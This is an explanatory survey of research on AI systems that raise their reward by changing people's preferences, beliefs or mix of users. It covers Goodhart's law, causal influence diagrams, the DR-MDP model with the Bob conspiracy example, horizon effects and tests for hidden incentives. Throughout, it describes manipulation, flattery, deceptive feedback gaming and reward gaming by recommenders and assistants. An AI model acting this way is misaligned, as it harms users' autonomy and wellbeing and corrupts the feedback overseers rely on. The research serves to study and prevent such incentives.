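# Changing people's preferences instead of satisfying them: AI systems that serve human-defined goals

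## How a goal defined by people makes people a means to it

Many AI systems learn from what people choose, click on or approve. Such a system can raise its score by serving those people better or by changing them so that they are easier to please. Similarly, a kitchen judged by customer satisfaction can cook better dinners, or it can serve dull food for a month so that customers rate an ordinary stew as highly as they used to rate a feast. The LessWrong post *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* gives the example of a cooking AI that learns from its owner's feedback. If it can easily persuade the owner to order toast, it no longer has to bake cakes.

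Ratings alone cannot show whether a system improved the dinner or lowered the customer's expectations. Suppose a customer's rating is the quality of the dinner minus the quality the customer expected. A dinner of quality 6 earns 1 point if the customer expected 5. The rating rises to 3 if the quality rises to 8, or if the quality stays at 6 and the expectation falls to 3. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) makes the general claim that once a system influences the preferences it serves, nobody can know whether it is doing a really good job or has altered its users so that it seems to. That is a little too strong, because an inspector could tell by tasting the food, though not from the ratings alone.

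### The basic terms

Here, customer satisfaction is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the owner really wants, which is good food. Developers train a learning system to maximize a number called the *reward*, which they usually compute from a proxy. Training adjusts the system's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its next action, such as which dish to send or which video to show. The *horizon* is the number of future steps of reward that training takes into account. The dull month lowers the kitchen's ratings now and raises them only later, so a kitchen judged only on tonight's ratings would have no reason to try it. Researchers call a system with a horizon of one step *myopic*. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that long-horizon training gives a system a direct incentive to shift people's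 preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

Most of the literature concerns recommender systems and AI assistants. A recommender system chooses which items from a large stock to show each person, such as the posts in a feed or the next video. Its operators commonly reward it for *engagement*, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time or return visits. An AI assistant is a language model that carries out requests in conversation. Its developers train it partly on human feedback. People rate or compare its answers, the developers fit a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method arose for tasks where it is hard to write down a reward directly. Developers use human preferences instead, so the people who hold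 those preferences become part of the process that produces the score.

### Goodhart's law, and why this case is different

The trouble with proxies is known in economics as Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about UK monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

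How bad the collapse is depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens to a goal $G$ as someone selects for ever higher values of a measure $M$, where $G = M + \xi$ and $\xi$ is the discrepancy. It proves that the outcome depends on the tail of $\xi$, meaning how often the discrepancy is enormous. In the weak form of the law, pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, and in the strong form it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form, where the goal keeps improving even though the measure no longer tracks it. The meal service could suffer the weak or the strong form. If customers' expectations sink while the dinners stay the same, the rising score is merely uninformative. If the kitchen then starts saving on ingredients because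 nobody complains, the customers eat worse than before.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind such failures. In the regressional form, selecting for a high measure also selects for luck. In the extremal form, extreme values of the measure may occur only in conditions where its old relationship to the goal fails. In the adversarial form, somebody with other goals may exploit the measure, and in the causal form, the intervention itself may break the link between measure and goal. Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates the causal form with a person who wants to be taller, notices that height correlates with basketball skill, and takes up basketball, which doesn't work because height contributes to skill but not the reverse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a parallel for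 language models. If long answers tend to be better because informative answers run long, a reward model may learn to score length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. Garrabrant recommends checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it.

That remedy does not help with the meal service, because customers' expectations do affect how they judge a dinner, and their judgment produces the score. A kitchen that lowers expectations has made no causal mistake, and it gets the higher score it wanted. The owner made the mistake of treating customers' expectations as constant. The closest of Manheim and Garrabrant's categories is the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. In their formal version, a regulator rewards an agent according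 to a metric, and the agent finds and changes another cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked or treated as constant.

A more accurate causal model would have saved the basketball player the effort, but it also makes it easier for a system to find ways to reach its goal by changing the customer. Two theorems suggest that capable systems will tend to have such models. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to perform well under a large enough set of changed conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. The proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as classification, so it does not apply to a recommender that changes its users.

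A later result comes closer. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can reach many goals, each made up of a sequence of sub-goals. They confront the agent with either-or choices between goals; since the agent is competent, its choice betrays which goal is the more likely to succeed, and from enough such choices they can reconstruct the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state of the world to another. The reconstruction $\hat P$ satisfies

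$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the greatest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and $\delta$ bounds its rate of failure relative to the best possible agent. Take a transition with an even chance, $P = 0.5$, and an agent that never falls short, $\delta = 0$. The error is then at most 0.1 when $n = 51$ and at most 0.05 when $n = 201$. Longer plans require a better model. For an agent that optimizes only immediate outcomes, Richens and colleagues prove that its behaviour need not contain any such model.

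The theorem assumes an environment whose rules stay fixed and in which every state can be reached from every other. These assumptions fit people poorly, since a customer who has lost the taste for something may never get it back. The agent may also remain ignorant of rare transitions. Still, the result supports the claim that a capable system with long-running tasks that depend on people will probably learn to predict how those people respond. It does not establish whether the system will use those predictions to change them.

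### Four changes behind one score

When a score rises after people spend time with a system, at least four different things may have happened, and discussions of the subject often treat them as the same.

The system may have changed what someone wants, which is a *preference shift*. For example, a customer who used to love spicy food now prefers it bland, and would pick bland food from a full menu. The full menu matters because people also change their orders when they can't get what they prefer. The LessWrong post imagines a person who strongly prefers pizza but whose cooking AI always fails at making it. That person may eventually settle for lasagne but would still take pizza if it were on offer, so only their orders have changed.

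The system may instead have changed what someone believes, rather than what they prefer. A customer who doubts an exotic recipe, then tries it and loves it, has learned something new about the dish, but their tastes are the same as before. A customer who gives up fish because the kitchen falsely claimed that all the fish in town is bad also has the same tastes, but now holds a false belief.

A system may also get a good rating by deceiving people about what it did. For example, a kitchen might serve pasta from a packet and call it fresh. The customer then has a false belief about the work being rated, so the rating no longer measures that work. An AI assistant does the same when it says it checked a source it never opened. *Feedback gaming* is the broader term for getting a good rating by influencing the rater, through flattery, deception or pressure, instead of by doing the task well.

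Finally, the average rating can rise because the mix of users has changed. If fussy customers cancel and easy-going ones stay, the average climbs although nobody has changed their mind. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory content appeals to users with extreme views and alienates moderate ones. The recommender system can register the resulting self-selection as better performance. In the paper's notation, the outlet has changed $P(x)$, the mix of users, whereas a system that changes a given user's interests changes $P(y \mid x)$, the response $y$ of a user of type $x$. A researcher can tell the two changes apart by following the same individuals, but not by comparing averages before and after.

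Preferences are hard to separate from beliefs. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learned in training that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her, and she ends up truly satisfied with a bad diet. She may now want different food, underestimate the risk, or just be less anxious. The paper's formal model combines preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single variable, the person's cognitive state, because each affects how the person evaluates what the assistant does. This simplifies the mathematics, but a result about cognitive states is not automatically a result about preferences. The categories are also not stable over time. Ashton and Franklin cite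 a 2012 study by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg in which the experimenters secretly altered participants' answers, and participants often changed their views to match the altered answers.

### When influence is manipulation

*Influence*, in the neutral sense, is any difference a system makes to a person's preferences, beliefs or moods, compared with a stated *baseline* of how these would have developed without the system. A news feed that keeps its readers informed influences them. A system has an *influence incentive* when influencing the person would raise its reward, whether or not it does so. *Manipulation* is objectionable influence, though definitions of it differ. Carroll, Chan and colleagues sort the existing definitions along four axes in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023).

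- **Incentive.** Would the behaviour raise the reward that the system receives in training?
- **Intent.** Does the system behave as though it were planning how its behaviour affects some objective? Carroll and colleagues say expressly that they mean nothing about minds or moral status; they want to separate a systematic pattern from an accident.
- **Covertness.** How far is the person unaware of the way in which the system is trying to change them?
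- **Harm.** Is the person worse off than if the system had not acted?

None of the four criteria is enough on its own to identify manipulation. A system still trying out actions at random may once, by chance, do something covert, harmful and profitable, and calling that manipulation seems too loose. Requiring intent would exclude such cases, but intent is hard to measure, and there is no consensus on how to do it. Covertness does the most to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they do not. Harm involves a value judgment, since somebody has to decide which changes are bad, and a separate literature covers what makes a change of preference legitimate.

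Some writers avoid that judgment by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply with the example of a system that orders mathematics exercises to improve learning. The system is designed to have an incentive to change what its students believe, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. The reply seems right, and it means that a system can have an incentive to influence people without being faulty.

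### From Bostrom's sponsor to Russell's clicks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and extreme version of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that also appears online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. An AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in roughly the intended way, by answering questions helpfully, displaying a delightful personality and making money. It gets better at this as it grows more capable, until it is intelligent enough to discover that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. Bostrom's point was that the AI's good track record was no evidence of what it would do next, since every gain in ability had made it more pleasing until the discovery.

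Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied the idea to existing products in *Human Compatible* (2019). Social media algorithms typically maximize the probability that a user clicks. Russell wrote that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show items the user likes (quoted in the blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, 2021). Bostrom's sponsor becomes easier to satisfy, whereas Russell's user becomes easier to predict, and someone can be highly predictable without being any happier. Russell's later essay *If We Succeed* (2022) also warns that a machine might gradually mold a person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, much as culture and propaganda mold people to comply with existing power structures. Russell traced the problem to what he calls the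 standard model of AI, in which people define a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it.

The 2021 post accepted the argument in principle but doubted that it described any system then in operation. Its objection was that making people more predictable is hard, and that the gain would probably be negligible compared with noise and with the much easier gain from showing people what they already like. Because this objection concerns the size of the effect, only evidence can answer it.

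### Four questions for the evidence

Russell's claim about social media holds only if the answer to each of four questions is yes.

1. **Can people be moved?** Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2022, which *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* takes up: "performative power", the ability of a firm that runs an algorithmic system to cause change in the people who use it.
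2. **Would moving them raise the score?** People may be easy to move in directions that earn the system nothing. The answer depends on the reward, the horizon and the cost of the change, and mathematical models can address it without any data on users.
3. **Does training find that route?** A profitable strategy may be too hard to learn, or some easier strategy may crowd it out.
4. **Does a deployed system take it?** Products differ from experiments in their data, their safeguards and the other goals their operators add.

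Krueger and colleagues define three terms for the middle of the list. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. It is *pursued* if the learner performs the behaviour. An incentive can be present but hidden, for example because a myopic algorithm does not account for the later effects of its own choices. A seemingly harmless change to the training method can then reveal it.

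A commenter in a forum discussion of the video *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* asked whether training would still select a model that shows a lot of extreme political content if that content did not make viewers any more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because such content also gets clicks straight away. If so, finding that a feed is full of extreme content, or even that its viewers' opinions have moved, would not establish that training rewarded the change in opinion. To establish that, researchers would have to vary the reward or the horizon and observe whether the system's behaviour changes. They can do this in a simulation, but on a commercial platform they need the owner's permission, which, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues note, owners rarely give, since the findings might damage their reputation.

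## When changing the person pays: the mathematical argument

Whether a system would score higher by changing people depends on what determines its score. Researchers can work out much of this without user data if they specify which variables affect which, and by how much. A causal diagram is enough to show whether a change in the person could affect the score at all. Researchers need a quantitative model to find out when the system would gain more from the change than it gives up to bring it about.

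### Paths from the system to its score

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses AI systems with *causal influence diagrams*, which consist of nodes joined by arrows. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop. The decision node stands for what the system chooses, the utility node for the score that training maximizes, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow from a node into the decision node means that the system has that node's information when it chooses.

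The recommender diagram has five nodes. The user's original opinions shape a model of those opinions, which the recommender uses to decide which posts to show. The posts and the original opinions together shape the user's influenced opinions, which the user holds after reading. Clicks, the utility node, depend on the posts and the influenced opinions. The posts therefore affect clicks both directly, since people click on what interests them, and indirectly, through the influenced opinions. The designers would rather the recommender didn't exploit the indirect path.

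Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if its effect on $X$ makes a difference to its utility $U$. To define this precisely, they imagine that the system follows its best policy $\pi^*$ while $X$ alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. They write the resulting utility as $U_{X_d}$. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy and given the information $\mathbf{pa}^D$ available at the decision,

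$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

Suppose the best policy is to show political posts, and users click on 60 out of 100 of them. Now imagine the same posts in front of the same users, but with the opinions those users would have formed after reading apolitical posts, and suppose that they click on only 40. The posts are identical in both cases, so the 20 extra clicks come from the change in opinions. (The definition requires only a difference, so an effect on opinions that cost the system clicks would satisfy it too.)

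The incentive is easy to check for, because a theorem shows that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. In the recommender diagram, the influenced opinions lie on such a path and the original opinions do not. An earlier definition missed this distinction because it counted every variable that a system would benefit from controlling. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) pointed out that this includes events the system cannot feasibly bring about. For example, a recommender might get more clicks if its users had arrived with different opinions, but it can't change the opinions they arrived with.

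The theorem is much more informative when there is no path, because the incentive is then absent whatever the numbers are. A path means only that some set of numbers would produce the incentive, and the actual numbers may not. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives. The diagram looks the same whether changed opinions account for half of all clicks or one in a million. Whoever draws the diagram also has to know the causal relationships in advance, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that it is often unclear what the nodes should be, because nobody can cleanly separate a person's preferences from their beliefs.

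The diagram covers a single decision. Carroll, Chan and colleagues adapt a diagram from Evans and Kasirzadeh that covers a series of visits. On each visit, the recommender chooses a post based on the user's current state and receives a reward. The post also affects the user's state on the next visit. If training maximizes the sum of rewards, a path leads from the current post through the user's next state to the next reward, which counts toward the utility. If training counts only the current reward, that path no longer leads to the utility.

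### A decision process in which the judge can change

To compare the gain from changing someone with the cost, Carroll, Foote and colleagues, whose 2024 paper introduced Alice and her diet, extend the standard model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process. In the standard model, a system finds itself in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and a single fixed reward function scores every step. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, lets the reward function change along the way. It is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$, in which

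- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the outside world;
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states $\theta$ the person can be in;
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the system;
- $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability that action $a_t$ leads to the next state of the world and the next cognitive state;
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ assigns to a step.

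A DR-MDP can be written as an ordinary decision process whose state includes the person's mind, but the usual notation would then suggest that each step should be scored by the person as they are at that step. A DR-MDP can also represent what someone thinks now of a situation in which they would think differently, such as their present horror at the idea of being happy but deceived.

Scoring each step by the person of that moment is nevertheless what many products do. A click comes from the user as they are when they click. Carroll and colleagues therefore argue that a recommender trained to maximize its total clicks over $H$ steps is in effect maximizing the *real-time reward*

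$$U_{\mathrm{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the cognitive state at step $t$. They compare this with seven other objectives that give different versions of the person a say.

The paper measures influence against a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that always does nothing. Under that policy, the person's cognitive states follow a possibly random course $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$, which the paper calls the natural reward evolution. A policy $\pi$ *influences* the person if it leads to a different distribution of courses, $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

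This definition is broader than Everitt and colleagues' definition because it includes side effects. If a system is rewarded only for acting at random, and random actions happen to change people, it has an influence incentive by the DR-MDP definition. It has no instrumental control incentive, because changing people adds nothing to its score. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition to be cautious, since side effects can also do harm. Their definition depends on someone deciding what "doing nothing" means, which isn't obvious for a feed that has to show something. In one example they count showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

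### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example has one state of the world and two cognitive states. Bob starts in his natural state, with no taste for conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see such content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but once he is one, he always wants to see it.

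The first push takes place while Bob still has his original preferences, so it earns $-100$. Every later push earns $+100$, because by then a believer is doing the scoring. Over $H$ steps the total is

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

If doing nothing earns 0 points, influencing Bob earns -100 over one step, 0 over two, 100 over three and 800 over ten. Because the two options tie at two steps, leaving Bob alone is still optimal there, and a strict incentive to influence him begins at three.

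The value of 0 for inaction fits the paper's table of optimal policies. That table shows the less desirable policy whenever two are tied, and it has the system starting to influence Bob at a horizon of two. In a companion example with the same structure, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise, and doing nothing earns 10 points a step while she is tired. Influence then loses at two steps, by 0 to 20, and still wins at three, by 100 to 30. (Another table in the appendix lists the influence on Bob as optimal at every horizon, which can't be right for a horizon of one.)

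The same sum works for any numbers. Let $K$ be the cost of the first push, $g$ the reward per step from the changed person and $c$ the reward per step from the unchanged one. Influence pays when $-K + g(H-1) > cH$, which for $g > c$ means

$$H > \frac{K+g}{g-c}.$$

Someone might object that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so terrible for Bob, his original self should rate the first push far below $-100$, and lower still the longer he would remain a believer. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would amount to strategic voting. If Bob may exaggerate his objection to block the change, then Bob the believer may exaggerate his enthusiasm to secure it, and each could keep trying to outdo the other. There is also a more practical answer for recommender systems. A user's revulsion usually affects the score only through a missing click, or at worst a cancelled account, and a missing click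 has the same effect on the score whether the user was bored or appalled.

Bob at least ends up wanting what he gets, but the person in another of the paper's examples does not. In the first cognitive state, this person gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. In the second, they give 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. They prefer to be left alone in both states, at every step. But they score everything 20 points higher in the second state, and only repeated influence keeps them there. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone scores 50 points, while influencing them at every step except the last scores 185. The system gets the higher score only because it has made the person rate everything more generously, much as the kitchen did when it lowered its customers' expectations.

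### The theorem

Examples with hand-picked numbers show only that such cases exist. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for problems with two cognitive states, "before" and "after". The person starts in "before". In some state of the world that the system can reach, a particular action moves them permanently to "after".

Let $\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns over an unlimited future, starting from state $s$ with a person in cognitive state $\theta$. Let $s'$ be the state of the world just after the influence, $s_0$ the initial state, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never change the person. The theorem states that if some policy $\pi$ satisfies

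$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{after}}) - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar{r}(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_{\text{before}}) > \epsilon$$

for a positive $\epsilon$, then maximizing real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the changed person would yield a higher average than the unchanged person could ever yield, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by making the change.

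The proof constructs a policy that does so. It goes to the state where influence is possible, takes the influencing action, and then behaves like $\pi$. Getting there may reduce reward, but it takes a fixed number of steps, $k$, so the effect of those steps on the average reward approaches zero as the horizon grows. The policy's long-run average is therefore the same as if the person had been in the "after" state all along, and it beats every policy in $\Pi_0$ by more than $\epsilon$ per step. Over a long horizon $h$, its total reward is more than $\epsilon h$ higher, so no policy that leaves the person alone can be optimal.

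The calculation is like one for an investment. Suppose the change subtracts 10,000 points once and raises the reward from 5 to 6 points per step. By the formula above, the change gives a higher total reward over any horizon longer than 10,006 steps.

The theorem assumes that a person has only two cognitive states, responds to a post with certainty, and can never change back. Real people don't fit the first two assumptions. The third matters most, and it doesn't hold for Bob, who recovers as soon as the system stops. We can work out his case by arithmetic without the theorem, but in other cases recovery reverses the answer. For example, a push might lose the system 100 points and then gain it 20 points per visit, against 0 for leaving the person alone. If the change is permanent, the push comes out ahead at any horizon beyond six visits. If it wears off after three visits, the system loses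 100 points and gains only 60 each time it repeats the push, so the push isn't worthwhile at any horizon.

### What a longer horizon changes

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether short horizons are safe, a conclusion the theorem might suggest. Some recommended myopic systems to avoid influence incentives, others gave examples of myopic systems that have them, and one argued that a longer horizon could remove certain kinds. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by separating three effects of the horizon.

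Lengthening the training horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and rules none out. A system trained in ten-step episodes cannot carry out a twenty-step plan during training. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of addiction, which a recommender can't produce in a single step but might produce over many.

A longer horizon also leaves more time for the gains from influence to outweigh the initial loss. The system can turn Bob into a believer in one step, but it gains from doing so only if at least two more steps follow.

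The third effect works in the opposite direction. Some influence brings immediate reward but does damage later, and a system optimizing over a short horizon doesn't count the damage. In the paper's example, a clickbait headline gets more clicks today than honest news, but it leaves readers disillusioned about the quality of the recommendations, so they click less afterwards.

Suppose that a trusting reader gives 3 points for clickbait and 2 for news, that a disillusioned reader gives nothing for clickbait and 1 for news, and that seeing clickbait once destroys trust permanently. A recommender with a horizon of one step compares 3 with 2 and shows clickbait. It can then earn at most 1 point per visit, for a total of 12 over ten visits, whereas showing news every time would have earned 20. A recommender that looks two steps ahead on every visit always shows news, because news now and clickbait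 next time would earn 5, while clickbait now and news next time would earn 4. It repeats this calculation on each visit, so it keeps postponing the clickbait. If the visits have a known end, however, it shows clickbait on the last one, because no later visit depends on the reader's trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

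Clickbait shows that a one-step horizon doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence. But it makes the reader harder to please, which doesn't help the system. The system gains from the click, and the loss of trust is a side effect. So the example doesn't support the claim that myopic systems benefit from making people easier to satisfy. They can benefit when the change and the reward fall within the same step, as in the diagram by Everitt and colleagues, where posts alter opinions and the altered opinions then produce clicks. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a language model that infers something about its user and tailors a single flattering answer to it. The flattery works before the user rates the answer, so the model needs no foresight to benefit.

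An example in the paper's appendix combines all three effects. Two pushes subtract 10 points each, and only the second changes the person. The changed person yields 9 points, then 8, then 7, falling by one each step and eventually going below zero. Leaving the person alone yields 1 point per step.

| Horizon | Total with influence | Total without | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 (no change yet possible) | 1 | leave alone |
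| 2 | −20 | 2 | leave alone |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | leave alone |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | leave alone |

Influence is optimal in this system only at horizons from 6 to 15, so a designer who tested it at horizons of 3 and 20 would miss the incentive. In a more contrived example, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one, so no general rule links horizon to incentive. Designers also can't tune the horizon for one kind of influence without affecting others. If they lengthen it to discourage clickbait, they may give the system enough time to benefit from slowly building addiction.

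Operators may not know their system's effective horizon. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video myopically, by predicted watch time for the whole session. That watch time depends partly on what the system recommends after the current video. Carroll and colleagues describe what happens when the operator repeatedly records how long sessions last, retrains the predictor on those records and deploys the new version, which picks the videos with the highest predictions. Each round measures the long-term results of the current policy and then improves on it, which is a standard algorithm for long-horizon learning called policy iteration. With accurate enough predictions, it converges on the best long-horizon policy, even though each choice is based on a single predicted number. The effective horizon is therefore the longest one built into the metric. In practice, predictions are noisy,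 users' habits drift, and operators filter and rearrange the results. Nobody has yet established how much these factors weaken the effect.

### Incentives that exist but have no effect

The calculations about Bob and the theorem both concern the optimal policy, the one a perfect learner would find. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, they establish only that an incentive is *present*, not that training would *reveal* it to an actual learner or that the learner would then *pursue* it.

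Krueger and colleagues illustrate the terms with a recommender that could drive some users away. If some types of user are harder to predict, losing them would raise the recommender's accuracy, so the incentive is present. A myopic learning algorithm hides the incentive, because training never connects today's recommendations with tomorrow's mix of users.

Population-based training, a common method for tuning learning systems, can then reveal the incentive. It trains several copies of a learner side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy may be as myopic as before, but the method compares them only after many steps. By then, a copy that happened to drive off its difficult users has a better score, so the method duplicates it. This happens even though the engineers haven't changed any learner's reward or horizon. Krueger and colleagues tested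 this mechanism in small artificial environments.

A system may not pursue an incentive even when its training method reveals it. It might be too hard for a recommender to learn which posts will drive people away, or there might be more to gain in another way, such as by changing the interests of the users who stay. Good behaviour is therefore difficult to interpret. If a recommender leaves its users' preferences alone, the incentive to change them may be absent, the training method may have hidden it, or the system may not have been able to learn to pursue it from the data it had. The operators could safely switch to a larger model or a new tuning method without checking again only if the incentive were absent.

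Hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour, so a system may still change people by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this to giving the system an incentive to keep people's preferences as they are, because they don't want to stop people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

### Are people too costly to change?

The usual reply is that changing people is hard. The 2021 blog post that doubted Russell's claim about clicks made this argument. Carroll, Chan and colleagues agree that a system that barely affects people will probably have no incentive to change them, since doing so would be impossible or not worth the effort. But they expect the incentive to be common where people are easy to influence, because rewards so often depend on what people do.

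The strength of the objection depends on whether the system can change the user at all and, if it can, whether it has to keep doing so. If no sequence of posts would ever turn a given user into a conspiracy theorist, the theorem doesn't apply, because the system can't reach the second cognitive state. If the change is possible and the system loses reward only once in making it, a long enough horizon makes up for the loss, however large it is. But if the user's old tastes keep returning, the system has to persuade the user again and again. This lowers the average reward from the changed person, which may then be no higher than the average from the unchanged person.

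One-off losses matter again if the system discounts future rewards, as learning systems commonly do. Suppose each step's reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. A gain of 100 points on every later step, forever, is then worth 900 points today. A one-off loss of 1,000 points would rule out the change at any horizon, whereas without discounting the change would produce a net gain from the twelfth step. A 10 per cent chance on each visit that the user leaves for good has the same effect on the sum. The theorem uses undiscounted totals, so it overstates the case for influence when users may leave for good.

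The blog post also argued that a recommender can gain much more easily by showing people what they already like. This doesn't work as an argument about the optimal policy. The theorem already compares changing a person with serving the unchanged person as well as possible, and a system can take both gains by changing people's tastes and then catering to them. Good matching does leave less to gain from changing people, since a user who already clicks on almost everything can hardly click on more. The argument is stronger when applied to training, where the system may mostly learn to match existing tastes because that gain is easier.

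The post also argued that noise would hide the gain from changing people. A perfect optimizer would pursue any gain, however small, but a real one has to detect it first. If influence adds 0.001 clicks per visit, and clicks per visit vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, it takes about $(0.3/0.001)^2 = 90{,}000$ visits before the random error in the average is as small as the gain. A large platform gets that many visits very quickly. The delay is probably the greater obstacle, since the extra clicks may arrive weeks after the posts that caused them, and the user will have seen hundreds of other posts in between.

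The difficulty of changing people can keep the mathematical argument from applying to a given product, but it does not refute the argument. Whether the argument applies depends on how much more a changed user would yield than the same user served well, how long the change lasts, how many users stay long enough for it to matter, and how far ahead the training effectively optimizes. In their examples, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system's designers know people's reward functions and how these change. In practice, the designers would have to estimate both from behaviour.

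## Simulated recommenders and simulated users

To test whether a training method actually finds the policies that earn high reward in theory, researchers need users to train the recommender on. They can rarely experiment on a platform's customers, so most simulate users with a program that includes a rule for how a user responds to what the recommender shows. The simulation can test whether training finds a way to increase reward by changing people, but only on the assumption that people follow the rule.

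### Two tests for hidden incentives

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues built two tests simple enough that a learner will almost certainly exploit an incentive once training has revealed it. In each test, the learner can improve its score in the intended way or by changing the data it later receives, and it passes if it uses only the intended way.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step and has no information to go on. The numbers and the hidden state $s$ follow

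$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \qquad s_{t+1} = 0 \text{ exactly when } \hat{y}_2 > 0.5,$$

where $\hat{y}_2$ is the learner's prediction of $y_2$ and $s$ is otherwise 1. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But a prediction above 0.5 for the second number switches off the randomness of the first, which is then exactly zero on the next step. Take $\sigma^2 = 1$. An honest learner has an expected squared error of $1 + 1 = 2$ per step. A learner that always predicts a shade over 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25 there and, from the second step on, none at all on the first. The trick costs 0.25 now and saves 1 later, so a learner that minimizes only its current error should never adopt it.

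The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more in either row, so a myopic agent should always defect and will earn −1/2 per round. An agent that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation counts as failure because the test is meant to show whether an agent intended to be myopic really is.

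Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, the outer loop that replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, the learners often failed. They failed most often when the population was large, which made it more likely to contain an outlier that gives up present reward, and when the intervals between rounds of selection were short.

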